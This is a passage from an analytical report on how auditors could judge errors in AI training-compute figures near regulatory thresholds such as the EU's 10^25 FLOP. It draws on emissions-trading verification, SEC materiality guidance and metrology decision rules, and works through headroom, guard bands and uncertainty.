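Financial auditors follow a similar procedure under the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), the British version of the standard on misstatements. They ask managers to correct every misstatement that isn't "clearly trivial", and must find out why if managers refuse. Article 22 has no exception for trivial errors, so in principle an ETS verifier has to raise even a single missing tonne.

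### Materiality beyond the percentage

Under Article 3(6) of the verification regulation, an error below the percentage level is still material if the verifier thinks it could affect how the competent authority treats the report. Auditors call this qualitative materiality. Under Article 22(3), a verifier "may" also consider such an error material if its size, nature and the circumstances in which it arose justify this.

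The word "may" gives the verifier discretion only in judging whether an error could affect the authority's treatment of the report. Once the verifier concludes that it could, the error is material by definition, and Article 27 doesn't let the verifier approve a report that contains a material error.

This judgement can only make the test stricter, since an error above the level is material however harmless it looks. Financial auditors have slightly more freedom. Under the Financial Reporting Council's standard, they may accept an error above their usual level if it only puts an amount on the wrong line of the balance sheet, is small compared with the lines involved, and doesn't affect profit or any key ratio.

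A small error could also cross a threshold set in emissions law. For example, a verifier normally needs the authority's approval to skip a site visit, but according to the European Commission's note on verification reports, no approval is needed for installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. Suppose a site reports 24,500 tonnes when the correct figure is 25,400. The error is 3.7%, below the site's 5% level, but it could help the site appear to qualify for the exemption.

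### What the verifier considers

The European Commission lists six questions for CBAM verifiers to consider:

- Can the operator correct the error?
- Has the operator refused to correct it?
- How likely is it to happen again?
- How long has it gone on?
- Was it intentional?
- Does it involve a breach of the monitoring rules?

The list has no weights or scores. Its underlying test is whether the error could influence someone who relies on the report, such as the authority or an importer. This test is close enough to the ETS definition for the list to be useful under the ETS too.

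Suppose a site that reports 200,000 tonnes a year has left out a backup boiler that emits 3,000 tonnes. The error is 1.5%, worth €240,000 at €80 per allowance. If the fuel invoices are available, the operator can correct the total in a few minutes, and refusing gives the verifier reason to wonder whether it is leaving other errors uncorrected. If a fire destroyed the invoices, the refusal is less suspicious, but the authority still doesn't have the right figure.

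It matters whether an error recurs because the percentage test is applied to each year separately. If the boiler is missing from ten annual reports, the operator has left out 30,000 tonnes, worth €2.4 million, even though the error never exceeds 1.5% in any year. A typing mistake of 3,000 tonnes is just as large in the year it happens, but it probably won't recur.

Intent affects how far the verifier can trust the rest of the report. If a manager removed the boiler's invoices on purpose, the verifier can't safely rely on the other invoices that manager supplied.

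A breach of the monitoring rules can be material even if the reported number is accurate. One example from the European Commission involves precursors, materials such as pig iron that go into a finished product. If no verifier has checked the supplier's emissions data for a precursor, the plant has to use a default value. A plant that uses the supplier's data anyway may have the right figure, but the authority has good reason not to accept it.

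The Commission's list doesn't mention errors that move a company across a legal threshold, though these clearly could influence an authority. Financial auditors have more explicit guidance on this.

### Small errors in company accounts

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) sets out how staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, interpret materiality, though it is not a binding rule. The staff describe a company that has overstated its net income by 4% and its earnings per share by two cents. The managers and the auditor treat this as immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff reject that reasoning, accepting a percentage as a first step but not as a substitute for considering all the circumstances.

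If two cents is 4%, the company earned about 50 cents per share and reported 52. If analysts had expected 51 cents, the error would hide that the company had missed their forecast. The SEC staff think a small misstatement may well be material in this case. They think the same of small misstatements that turn a loss into a profit, increase managers' bonuses, conceal an unlawful transaction, or affect whether the company complies with a loan agreement or a regulatory requirement.

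A percentage test based on profit will always catch an error that turns a loss into a profit, but a percentage test based on total training compute can miss an error that keeps a model below a compute threshold. Suppose a company with revenue of €500 million reports a profit of €1 million when it actually lost €1 million. The €2 million error is only 0.4% of revenue, but it is 200% of the reported profit. Any error that turns a loss into a profit must be larger than the reported profit. In contrast, an error of 0.1% in total training compute can be enough to keep the reported total below 10^25 FLOP.

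Loan agreements are a better comparison. Suppose a bank can demand early repayment if a company's current assets fall below 1.5 times its current liabilities. The company reports current assets of €151 million and current liabilities of €100 million, but has overstated its inventory by €2 million. The error is 1.3% of its current assets, but the true ratio is 1.49, so the bank could demand early repayment.

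The Financial Reporting Council lists compliance with regulatory requirements first among the circumstances that can make a small error material, but warns that none of them necessarily does. Its instruction to consider the size and nature of a misstatement, and the circumstances in which it occurred, is worded almost identically to Article 22(3).

The SEC staff consider intent strong evidence that an error is material, though not enough on its own. Managers who deliberately change a figure presumably expect somebody to care about the difference. Even an immaterial misstatement can be unlawful if it is deliberate, because US law separately requires listed companies to keep reasonably accurate books.

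Another of the SEC staff's factors is whether the misstated item can be measured precisely or only estimated. For training compute, this means that leaving out a fine-tuning run recorded in the provider's logs is more serious than an equally large disagreement about utilisation.

### The training run that passes at 5%

In the earlier example, a provider reported 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model and the auditor calculated 10.05 × 10^24. The 3.6% error is below a 5% threshold, but correcting it takes the model past 10^25 FLOP, so the provider has to notify the Commission and takes on the systemic-risk duties. The error would therefore be material under the ETS definition, because it could change how the authority treats the model.

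Rounding could hide the fact that the corrected total exceeds the threshold. To two significant figures, as in a notification, the total is 1.0 × 10^25, which appears to equal the threshold, and the presumption applies only to models above it. The provider should therefore compare the unrounded total with the threshold.

If the provider corrects the figure and notifies the Commission, no misstatement remains. The auditor has to judge whether the error was material only if the provider refuses or disputes the correction.

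If the corrected total were 9.9 × 10^24 instead, the case for materiality would be weaker, because the authority would probably treat 9.7 and 9.9 alike. The auditor would still have to consider the other factors, such as whether the gap in the provider's count of synthetic data could also affect its next model.

The auditor should also look harder for other errors in that case. Under the Financial Reporting Council's standard, auditors must consider changing their plan when the errors they have found add up to nearly the materiality level, because undetected errors could take the total over it. Similarly, if a compute auditor's corrected total is 9.9 × 10^24, an undetected understatement of about 1% would bring it to the threshold.

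Overstatements can be material for the same reason. If a provider reports 10.2 × 10^24 and the correct figure is 9.9 × 10^24, the 2.9% error puts the reported figure above the threshold and subjects the provider to duties that shouldn't apply.

Some disputes are about the rules rather than the provider's figures. Suppose the provider reports 9.8 × 10^24 and the auditor wants to add 0.3 × 10^24 for running a reward model, which the guidelines don't clearly include or exempt. When SEC staff assess whether a company kept reasonably accurate books, they are more lenient about an uncorrected item if reasonable people could disagree about how to account for it. A compute auditor could similarly give the authority both totals and explain the disagreement, instead of calling the lower total a misstatement.

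The ETS definition would need a small change to work for compute. It refers to how the authority treats a report, but an EU provider that estimates its model's training compute at below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to submit one. A compute rule should instead refer to whether the error could change the legal status of the model or its developer.

### What happens to the report

Article 27 gives the verifier four possible opinions. The compute cases in the table are hypothetical, since no compute rule has an equivalent system.

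| Opinion | Example in emissions | Comparable compute case |
|---|---|---|
| The report is satisfactory | The operator has added the missing boiler | The provider has corrected its total to 10.05 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The report contains uncorrected material misstatements | The operator refuses to correct an error above the level | The provider insists on 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The scope of the verification was too limited | Essential data are missing, or the authority hasn't approved the monitoring plan | The provider deleted its records of synthetic data generation |
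| Departures from the monitoring plan or permit leave too much doubt | The operator has no procedure to make sure it has counted every fuel | The provider can't show that its list of training runs is complete |

Only the first opinion is positive. The verifier can give either of the last two without finding any error in the total, so an operator can't get its report approved by withholding evidence.

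Under the European Commission's CBAM guidance, a satisfactory report that contains small errors receives the opinion "verified with comments". ETS verifiers must describe every uncorrected misstatement, including its size, the part of the report it affects and why it is or isn't material. The authority therefore learns about errors that didn't make the report fail.

When an operator corrects an error, the verifier records it only in its internal files, which the authority can ask to see. This gives operators a mild incentive to cooperate. This practice would be less suitable for a compute figure that ends up just below a threshold, because the authority would probably want to know if the provider's first total had been much lower.

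The competent authority has to make its own conservative estimate of emissions when a report fails verification. According to the European Commission's 2012 guidance, it also has to do so when the operator submits no verified report or the authority discovers that the verifier wasn't properly accredited. A chart in the Commission's 2022 quick guide shows that the authority can either accept the report or prescribe the emissions itself.

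Suppose an operator has lost its records for one fuel, and the remaining evidence suggests emissions of 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes. An authority that wants to rule out an underestimate would use 60,000. The operator might then pay €800,000 for 10,000 tonnes it never emitted.

A conservative estimate would have a more abrupt effect for training compute. In the example run, the stages other than synthetic data total 9.25 × 10^24 FLOP. If the evidence showed only that synthetic data took between 0.4 and 1.2 × 10^24, the run's total would be between 9.65 and 10.45 × 10^24. Using the higher figure would trigger the full set of systemic-risk duties, even though the model may be below the threshold.

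### Whether judgement makes the result unpredictable

An obvious objection to qualitative materiality is that two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same error, and a company can't know in advance which verifier it will get. Financial auditing provides some support for this objection. The SEC bulletin mentions research that found auditors' materiality judgements weren't uniform, although another study suggested that many auditors used a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income.

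The people judging whether an error is material may also have a stake in the outcome. In *Assessing Materiality*, a statement from the SEC's accounting office, Munter (2022) warned that correcting past accounts can cost executives part of their pay, lower the share price and lead to lawsuits. A company or auditor influenced by those consequences isn't assessing the error objectively. Munter added that the office had seen a greater need for objectivity, particularly in assessing qualitative factors.

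At least part of that concern was about companies using qualitative arguments to excuse large errors. Moss Adams' *SEC Statement on Assessing Materiality* (2022) explains that it may be difficult to justify calling a large error immaterial on qualitative grounds. An ETS verifier can't do so at all, because any uncorrected error above the percentage level is automatically material.

The main argument for judgement is that a fixed percentage encourages errors just below it. The SEC issued its bulletin after its chairman, Arthur Levitt, responded to companies' growing use of "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. In the *Journal of Accountancy* in 2000, DePree and Grant described the misuse of materiality as one of the most popular ways to manage earnings.

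If 5% were the only test and operators had no duty to correct smaller errors, they would have an incentive to understate their emissions. An operator whose site emitted 400,000 tonnes in a year could report 381,000, stay just within the limit, and save €1.52 million at €80 per allowance. For training compute, the same rule would in effect raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to almost 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP for any provider willing to understate its total.

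To make the verifier's judgement more predictable, the ETS also requires the verifier to record the reasons for its materiality decisions and an independent reviewer who took no part in the checks to examine them before the verifier issues its report. An operator can usually avoid the judgement by correcting the error.

Deciding whether an error is material takes less judgement with a compute threshold than in most financial cases. A financial auditor has to consider what a reasonable investor would think, whereas a compute auditor can compare the corrected total with 10^25 FLOP. The auditor and the developer may still disagree about the corrected total, but a percentage test has the same problem. A compute rule could therefore make any uncorrected error material if correcting it would move the total across a threshold, whatever its percentage. Auditors would then need qualitative judgement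 mainly for other errors, such as a deliberate omission when the corrected total is still only 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

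## How much error in a FLOP count to tolerate

The effect of an error in a training compute total depends on how close the total is to a threshold, because the total determines a legal status. In emissions reporting, doubling an error doubles the harm, since the total determines a bill.

Suppose a provider trains a model with 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and understates the total by 1%, 2% or 4%. A 1% error leaves the reported figure at about 1.01 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold of 10^25. A 2% error lowers it to 9.996 × 10^24, so the model no longer appears to pose systemic risk, and a 4% error has the same effect. If the model had used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, even a 50% understatement would not have changed its status.

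That status has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold, the Commission can itself designate the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the systemic-risk duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, so the provider may already have been in breach for months.

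A flat percentage tolerance makes sense for a bill because it limits the error to the same share of every bill. For training compute, a 5% tolerance is stricter than necessary for a model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because an error of that size could not move it across the 10^25 threshold, and too lenient for a model at 9.7 × 10^24.

### Four rules applied to the same figures

Headroom measures how close a reported figure is to the threshold above it:

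headroom = (threshold − reported figure) / reported figure

An understatement can hide a crossing only if it is larger than the headroom. The table applies four possible rules to five reported figures, using the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. All amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, except the headroom percentages. The last four columns give the highest true total that each rule would let through, and a value above 10 in those columns means the rule could miss a crossing.

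| Reported | Headroom | Flat 5% | Stricter for larger runs | Loose 30% | Headroom rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 100% | 5.25 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 8.0 | 25% | 8.4 | 8.16 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 9.5 | 5.3% | 9.98 | 9.69 | 12.35 | 10 |
| 9.7 | 3.1% | 10.19 | 9.89 | 12.61 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.0% | 10.40 | 10.10 | 12.87 | 10 |

These rules are illustrations, and no authority has adopted any of them as a materiality level for compute. The second imitates the ETS, with a level of 5% for runs up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 2% for larger ones. The third treats the Commission's 30% estimation margin as if it were a materiality level.

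A percentage rule can miss a crossing of the 10^25 FLOP threshold when the reported figure is below the threshold but above the threshold divided by one plus the percentage. That lower point is 7.69 × 10^24 FLOP for a 30% rule, 9.52 × 10^24 for a 5% rule, and 9.80 × 10^24 for a 2% rule. Even a 0.5% rule could miss a crossing when the reported figure is above 9.95 × 10^24.

Making the percentage stricter for larger runs narrows the gap, but size is the wrong basis for strictness here. In emissions trading, extra checking at a large site can protect more allowances, but a large training run isn't necessarily near a threshold. A run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP is four times the EU threshold and would need to be 2.5 times as large to reach 10^26. This rule would still give it the same 2% level as a run of 9.9 × 10^24, which is just below the EU threshold.

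Erben and colleagues come closest to a published proposal for a tolerance. They call for "an allowed margin of error" in compute reporting but don't give a number. They do suggest that operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute could be exempt from detailed tracking unless the authority asks about them. They chose 20% by rounding up the roughly 18% difference that remains between the two standard estimation methods after averaging.

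If a provider left those operations out of its total, a reported figure of 8.0 × 10^24 could mean a true total of almost 10^25, and any higher figure could mean a true total above 10^25. It would therefore be safer to exempt the provider only from tracking those operations in detail, and still have it include a rough estimate of them in its total.

The headroom rule treats an error as material if it is larger than the headroom, that is, if the corrected total would be above the threshold. Any crossing that the auditor can establish is therefore material. On its own, though, the rule would accept a report of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used twice as much.

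### Using headroom to plan an audit

An auditor can calculate headroom before finding any errors and use it to decide how much to check. Suppose the auditor picks chip-hours at random from the provider's invoices and looks for each one in the compute records. If the true total were exactly 10^25 FLOP, a provider reporting 9.7 × 10^24 would have left out 3% of it. Assuming the invoices are complete and every chip-hour represents the same amount of compute, the auditor would need 99 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip-hour.

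At 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 14 checks would be enough. At 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 59 would be needed, and at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 299 would be needed.

A provider could try to attract less scrutiny by reporting a lower figure, but it would have to hide a larger omission. If the true total is 1.01 × 10^25, reporting 9.9 × 10^24 means leaving out 2% of the compute. Reporting 8.0 × 10^24 means leaving out 21%, which the auditor would probably find with only 14 checks.

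The auditor has to calculate headroom separately for each law, using the operations that law counts. A model with 9.7 × 10^25 operations is far above the EU threshold but would need only 3.1% more to reach the one in California, New York and Illinois. If the reported figure is just above a threshold, the auditor needs the distance down to it, because an overstatement could have put the model over. At 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, the distance down to the EU threshold is about 2% of the reported figure.

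Headroom helps only with errors that someone can find and correct. Uncertainty that remains after correction needs a different remedy, such as a guard band.

### Why accuracy still matters far from a threshold

Regulators need compute figures to follow trends and decide where to set thresholds, but outside estimates leave large gaps. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 FLOP criterion and another 126 that might be above it.

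But trend data don't need to be very precise. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a 5% error equals less than two weeks of growth and a 30% error about two months. Errors that all go in the same direction are worse, especially if they start partway through the series. If providers began leaving reinforcement learning out of their counts just as it became a large part of training, growth would appear to slow when it hadn't.

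A single error could matter more if regulators tied the threshold to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues discuss the option of setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 4 × 10^26 FLOP but its developer reported 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 instead of 4 × 10^25. That error would exempt another company's model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the duties.

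A figure that is far from today's threshold may be close to a future one. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they think the current one covers too many models. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. If the Commission chose 10^26, a model reported at 9.7 × 10^25 would go from nearly ten times the threshold to 3% below it.

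Further training can also bring a model closer to the threshold. Suppose the provider reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is 8.4 × 10^24. The 5% error does not affect the model's status. The provider then adds 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which it counts correctly. Because of the original error, the reported total is now 9.7 × 10^24, below the threshold, while the true total is 1.01 × 10^25, above it.

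Accuracy can matter well above the threshold too. When a provider argues that its model is an exception, the European Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider that reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 1.5 × 10^25 still has to notify, but the error makes its model look less advanced.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

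The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. By the standard formula, training on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and ten times as much for one with 100 billion. A fixed limit could therefore cover only the larger model, even if the modifications were otherwise the same.

This test can make a small error important at almost any scale. Suppose a developer reports training an open model with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company uses 1.95 × 10^24 to modify it. A third of the reported figure is 2.0 × 10^24, so the second company isn't a provider under this test. An auditor then finds that the developer counted one run twice and the true figure is 5.7 × 10^24. A third of that is 1.9 × 10^24, so the second company is a provider.

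The developer overstated its compute by exactly 5% of the reported figure, so the error would pass a 5% test. The original model has 67% headroom below 10^25, so the error doesn't change that model's status. But any overstatement above 2.5% would have changed the second company's position. The developer's auditor couldn't have known this without knowing how much compute the second company had used.

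The limit also depends on which operations the original figure includes. If the original model doesn't pose systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributed to updating its parameters. If generating synthetic data had used 0.6 × 10^24 of the 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the correct base would be 5.4 × 10^24 and the limit 1.8 × 10^24. A modifier could get this wrong by using a total that the developer had correctly prepared for the 10^25 test.

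According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a modifier that can't know or estimate the original model's compute uses a fallback limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is another general-purpose model. In the example, the fallback limit would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the modification would use almost 60 times that. Like the ETS rule for missing data, the fallback usually works against the company that lacks the figure. Whether the original developer discloses its compute can therefore matter much more than a 5% error.

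The consequences are usually lighter than those of crossing 10^25. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need only cover the modification. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the new provider takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

In 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to meet the test, but that could change quickly. The additional training for Cursor's Composer 2.5 took more than five times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

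### Combining headroom with a percentage

One way to meet these needs is to treat an uncorrected error as material if it exceeds 5% of the reported figure or the headroom, whichever is smaller. This rule is a suggestion that follows from the comparison above, and no compute law or guideline contains it.

The tolerated error would be 5% up to 9.52 × 10^24 FLOP, then shrink steadily to zero at the threshold, without a sudden drop like the one in the ETS at 500,000 tonnes. Under the same approach, the tolerance for overstatements would rise from zero just above the threshold to 5% at about 1.053 × 10^25 FLOP.

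The 5% threshold is partly a convention, and trend data alone would justify a looser one. But under the simplified sampling above, tightening the threshold from 20% to 5% only raises the number of checks from 14 to 59. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so any company training at that scale should be able to afford 45 more checks. If compute rules followed the ETS in requiring companies to fix every error the auditor finds, the threshold would also apply only to errors left uncorrected.

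The combined rule wouldn't catch every error that affects a modifier, since an error of 2.5% was enough to do so in the example. The modifier's auditor would have to calculate how close the modifier was to the one-third limit and, if it was close, ask the original developer for a more reliable figure.

### Whether small errors matter if compute is a loose guide to capability

One objection is that nobody can tell from a 3% difference in training compute which of two models is more capable. The evidence for this is strong. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts fairly well how good a language model is at guessing the next token, but doesn't reliably predict its performance on individual tasks.

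Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a maths benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took about 2% as much compute as its original training. In another case, training Tülu 405B to prefer more useful answers used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the model's total, and raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. They also cite 2025 research by Hsiao and Dutta suggesting that reasoning improves markedly at around 1.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

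The threshold has also become less useful for identifying the most advanced models. Bertuzzi pointed out in April 2026 that it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier, and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months.

On this view, no one can tell whether a model trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is less risky than one trained with 1.005 × 10^25, so an auditor would waste a week spent telling them apart. Erben and colleagues defend their 20% exemption on similar grounds. They argue that compute thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude, so overestimating a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as 4 × 10^25 hardly matters.

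The doubling in their example doesn't change the run's regulatory status because both figures are between the EU and US thresholds. The same doubling would take a run from 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and change its status in the EU. The Act's threshold has no margin for error, and an auditor has no authority to add one.

Tolerating errors near the threshold wouldn't make the threshold a better guide to capability. Suppose two providers each train a model with 1.005 × 10^25 FLOP. One counts correctly and has to notify the Commission. The other leaves out a fine-tuning run, calculates 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and doesn't notify the Commission. A 5% tolerance would allow this difference in treatment, even though it results only from a counting mistake.

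The AI Act already has better ways to deal with a poor match between compute and risk, including exceptions, designations and changes to the threshold. The objection is stronger under the three US state laws, which have no exception for a developer to argue. But it is an argument for legislators to change the definition, and an auditor who accepted a wrong total would be changing the definition for only one company.

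The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum fine, and it could still consider the weak link between compute and capability when setting the penalty. If a provider made an honest 1% error and corrected it promptly, the Commission could reasonably treat the late notification as a minor breach while applying the systemic-risk duties in full.

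## Judging a claim just below a regulatory threshold

A training compute figure is still an estimate after an auditor has corrected every error it found. If the corrected figure is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU threshold of 10^25 is 5.3% higher. The remaining uncertainty may be larger than that, so the true total might still be above the threshold.

Laboratories have the same problem when, say, the mercury in a water sample measures just below the legal limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) covers the theory. OIML is the intergovernmental organisation for measurement law, and its guide reproduces JCGM 106, a text by a joint committee of international measurement bodies. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, is a shorter practical version. Applied to compute, their procedure has three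 steps:

1. Correct all known errors.
2. State the uncertainty that remains.
3. Apply a decision rule that the parties fixed before the measurement.

A decision rule sets out how to allow for uncertainty when deciding whether something meets a requirement. ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule beforehand because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Stating the uncertainty

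Suppose a provider calculates 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the auditor finds that a fine-tuning run of 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP is missing. The auditor should correct the total to 9.5 × 10^24 rather than keep the original figure and widen its uncertainty, because the omission makes the total too low, and uncertainty covers errors that could go in either direction. The formulas in the OIML guide are meant for measurements already corrected for every known significant bias.

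The guides express the remaining uncertainty as one standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. If the possible values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this is about half the ± figure that the ETS rules use, because they require 95% confidence.

A provider with good logs might know its chip-hours to within 1%, its chips' average speed to within 2.5%, and its synthetic data compute to within 1.3% of the total, all as standard uncertainties. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 1² + 2.5² + 1.3², or about 3%. A provider that guesses its utilisation from similar runs might be uncertain by 10% on that input, which makes its total uncertain by at least 10%, however carefully it counts everything else.

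### The chance that the true total is over

The calculation needs only the distance to the threshold, measured in standard uncertainties:

*z* = (threshold − claim) / standard uncertainty

The chance that the true total is above the threshold is 1 − Φ(*z*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a claim of 9.5 × 10^24 with a standard uncertainty of 10%, *z* is 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53 and the chance is about 30%. With an uncertainty of 3%, *z* is 1.75 and the chance is about 4%.

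| Claim (10^24 FLOP) | 3% uncertainty | 10% uncertainty | 15% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | Almost 0% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 9.0 | 0.01% | 13% | 23% |
| 9.5 | 4% | 30% | 36% |
| 9.9 | 37% | 46% | 47% |

To keep the chance at or below 5%, *z* must be at least 1.645. The highest acceptable claim is then 10^25 / (1 + 1.645*r*), where *r* is the relative standard uncertainty. That is about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 10% uncertainty and 9.5 × 10^24 at 3%.

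These results assume that the uncertainty is a percentage of the claim, that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that nobody has other information about the true total. The normal distribution matters little, because the 30% barely changes if the errors multiply instead of add, which is more realistic for a product of several inputs.

The assumption that no bias remains matters much more. If the provider has missed another 2% of its compute and nobody has noticed, the real chance that the total exceeds the threshold rises from 30% to 37% with 10% uncertainty, but from 4% to 14% with 3% uncertainty. The reliability of a precise estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for omissions.

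### Three decision rules

Simple acceptance means comparing the estimate directly with the limit. A claim of 9.5 or even 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP counts as below 10^25, whatever its uncertainty. The OIML guide also calls this "shared risk", because both sides accept the consequences of wrong decisions. The chance of a wrong decision approaches 50% close to the limit, so users normally also cap the uncertainty. For example, officials testing measuring instruments may require twice the standard uncertainty of the test to be no more than a third of the instrument's permitted error.

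Under guarded acceptance, an estimate passes only if it is below the legal limit by at least a set margin, called the guard band. A common choice is twice the standard uncertainty, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting any particular item to 2.3%.

At 3% uncertainty, this band puts the highest acceptable claim at 9.43 × 10^24 FLOP, so a claim of 9.5 × 10^24 fails. A narrower band, which limits the chance of wrong acceptance to 5%, raises the highest acceptable claim to 9.53 × 10^24, and the same claim passes. Both rules are reasonable. ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, used the wider band in the edition that the OIML guide describes, while ILAC lists the narrower one for the 2017 edition. If nobody had fixed the rule in advance, the provider would argue for the narrower band and a cautious authority for the wider one.

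Guarded rejection sets the acceptance limit beyond the regulatory threshold, so that an authority acts only on clear evidence. The OIML guide gives the example of a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

| Rule | Highest claim treated as below 10^25, at 3% uncertainty | At 10% uncertainty | Chance of being over at that claim |
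|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 10.0 × 10^24 | 10.0 × 10^24 | 50% |
| Guarded acceptance | 9.5 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Guarded rejection | 10.5 × 10^24 | 12.0 × 10^24 | 95% |

A laboratory can also use a guard band on each side of the limit and report four results instead of two, which ILAC calls pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A claim of 9.5 × 10^24 with 10% uncertainty would be a conditional pass. A model's legal status can't be conditional, but an authority could use the four results to decide how closely to examine a claim.

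The European Commission's guidelines in effect apply simple acceptance, because they compare the provider's estimate directly with the threshold. Laboratories have to follow a decision rule that legislation prescribes, and a compute auditor would presumably have to do the same. The auditor could report that a claim has a 30% chance of being wrong, but it couldn't add a guard band to the AI Act on its own.

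### What the 30% margin leaves undecided

The Commission caps uncertainty at a 30% estimation margin, which is far too loose to make simple acceptance reliable near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Even if the true total is certain to be within 30% of the reported figure, a model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 14.3 × 10^24 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold. The lower limit is 10^25 divided by 1.3, and the upper limit is 10^25 divided by 0.7.

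For a claim of 9.5 × 10^24, the margin runs from 6.65 to 12.35 × 10^24. The guidelines don't give a confidence level, so the chance of being over depends on how the provider interprets 30%:

- If it is a 95% range, the standard uncertainty is 15% and the chance is 36%.
- If every value within the margin is equally likely, the chance is 41%.
- If it is one standard deviation, the chance is 43%.

The highest claim that keeps the chance at 5% depends even more on how the 30% is read. It would be 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on the first reading, 7.9 × 10^24 on the second and 6.7 × 10^24 on the third. An authority that wanted guard bands would therefore have to define what the 30% means first, or require a standard uncertainty instead.

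### Who should bear the doubt

If a model is wrongly included, its provider must meet the systemic-risk duties even though the law didn't presume that the model was risky. The public loses the protection of those duties when a model that is over the threshold is missed. If missing a model is *k* times as harmful as including one by mistake, including a model whenever the probability that it is over the threshold exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*) minimizes the expected harm.

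Simple acceptance is the right rule if the two mistakes are equally bad. A 5% limit makes sense only if missing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly flagging one. That ratio is hard to justify by danger alone, because compute only loosely predicts capability. The speeding rule implies that a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as letting a speeder go, which is also debatable.

Guard bands also flag many cases that comply. In another OIML example, a factory makes 100 resistors, of which 90 meet the specification. Inspectors use a narrow guard band and accept 84, of which only one is faulty. But seven of the 16 they reject are good.

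The better argument for a guard band is that it rewards accurate measurement. A provider that cuts its standard uncertainty from 10% to 3% can raise its highest acceptable claim from 8.6 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which allows 11% more training compute. Under simple acceptance, its highest acceptable claim would stay the same. Better measurement also reduces both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, whereas moving the limit reduces one and increases the other. In an OIML calculation for simple acceptance, cutting the uncertainty to a fifth of its original value reduced wrong acceptances from about 0.1% to 0.04% of all items and wrong rejections from about 1.5% to 0.07%.

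Guarded rejection has the opposite effect if the band depends on each provider's own uncertainty. A provider with 10% uncertainty could report up to 12.0 × 10^24 and still escape the duties, while one with 3% could report only up to 10.5 × 10^24. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by basing its guard band on a maximum uncertainty that is the same for every laboratory. A compute authority could likewise set one maximum uncertainty for all providers and base its guard band on that.

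The authority should probably use different rules for different decisions. It could use guarded acceptance to decide which claims need no further questions. A claim of 9.5 × 10^24 with 10% uncertainty would then lead to a request for records, which would take an honest provider little work to answer. Simple acceptance could still determine the model's status, as it does now, using the best figure available after that request. Before imposing a fine, the authority should want the kind of confidence that the police want before issuing a ticket. Uncertainty would then count mostly against the provider when the only consequence is paperwork, and mostly against the authority when the consequence is a fine.

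### Choosing the lower figure

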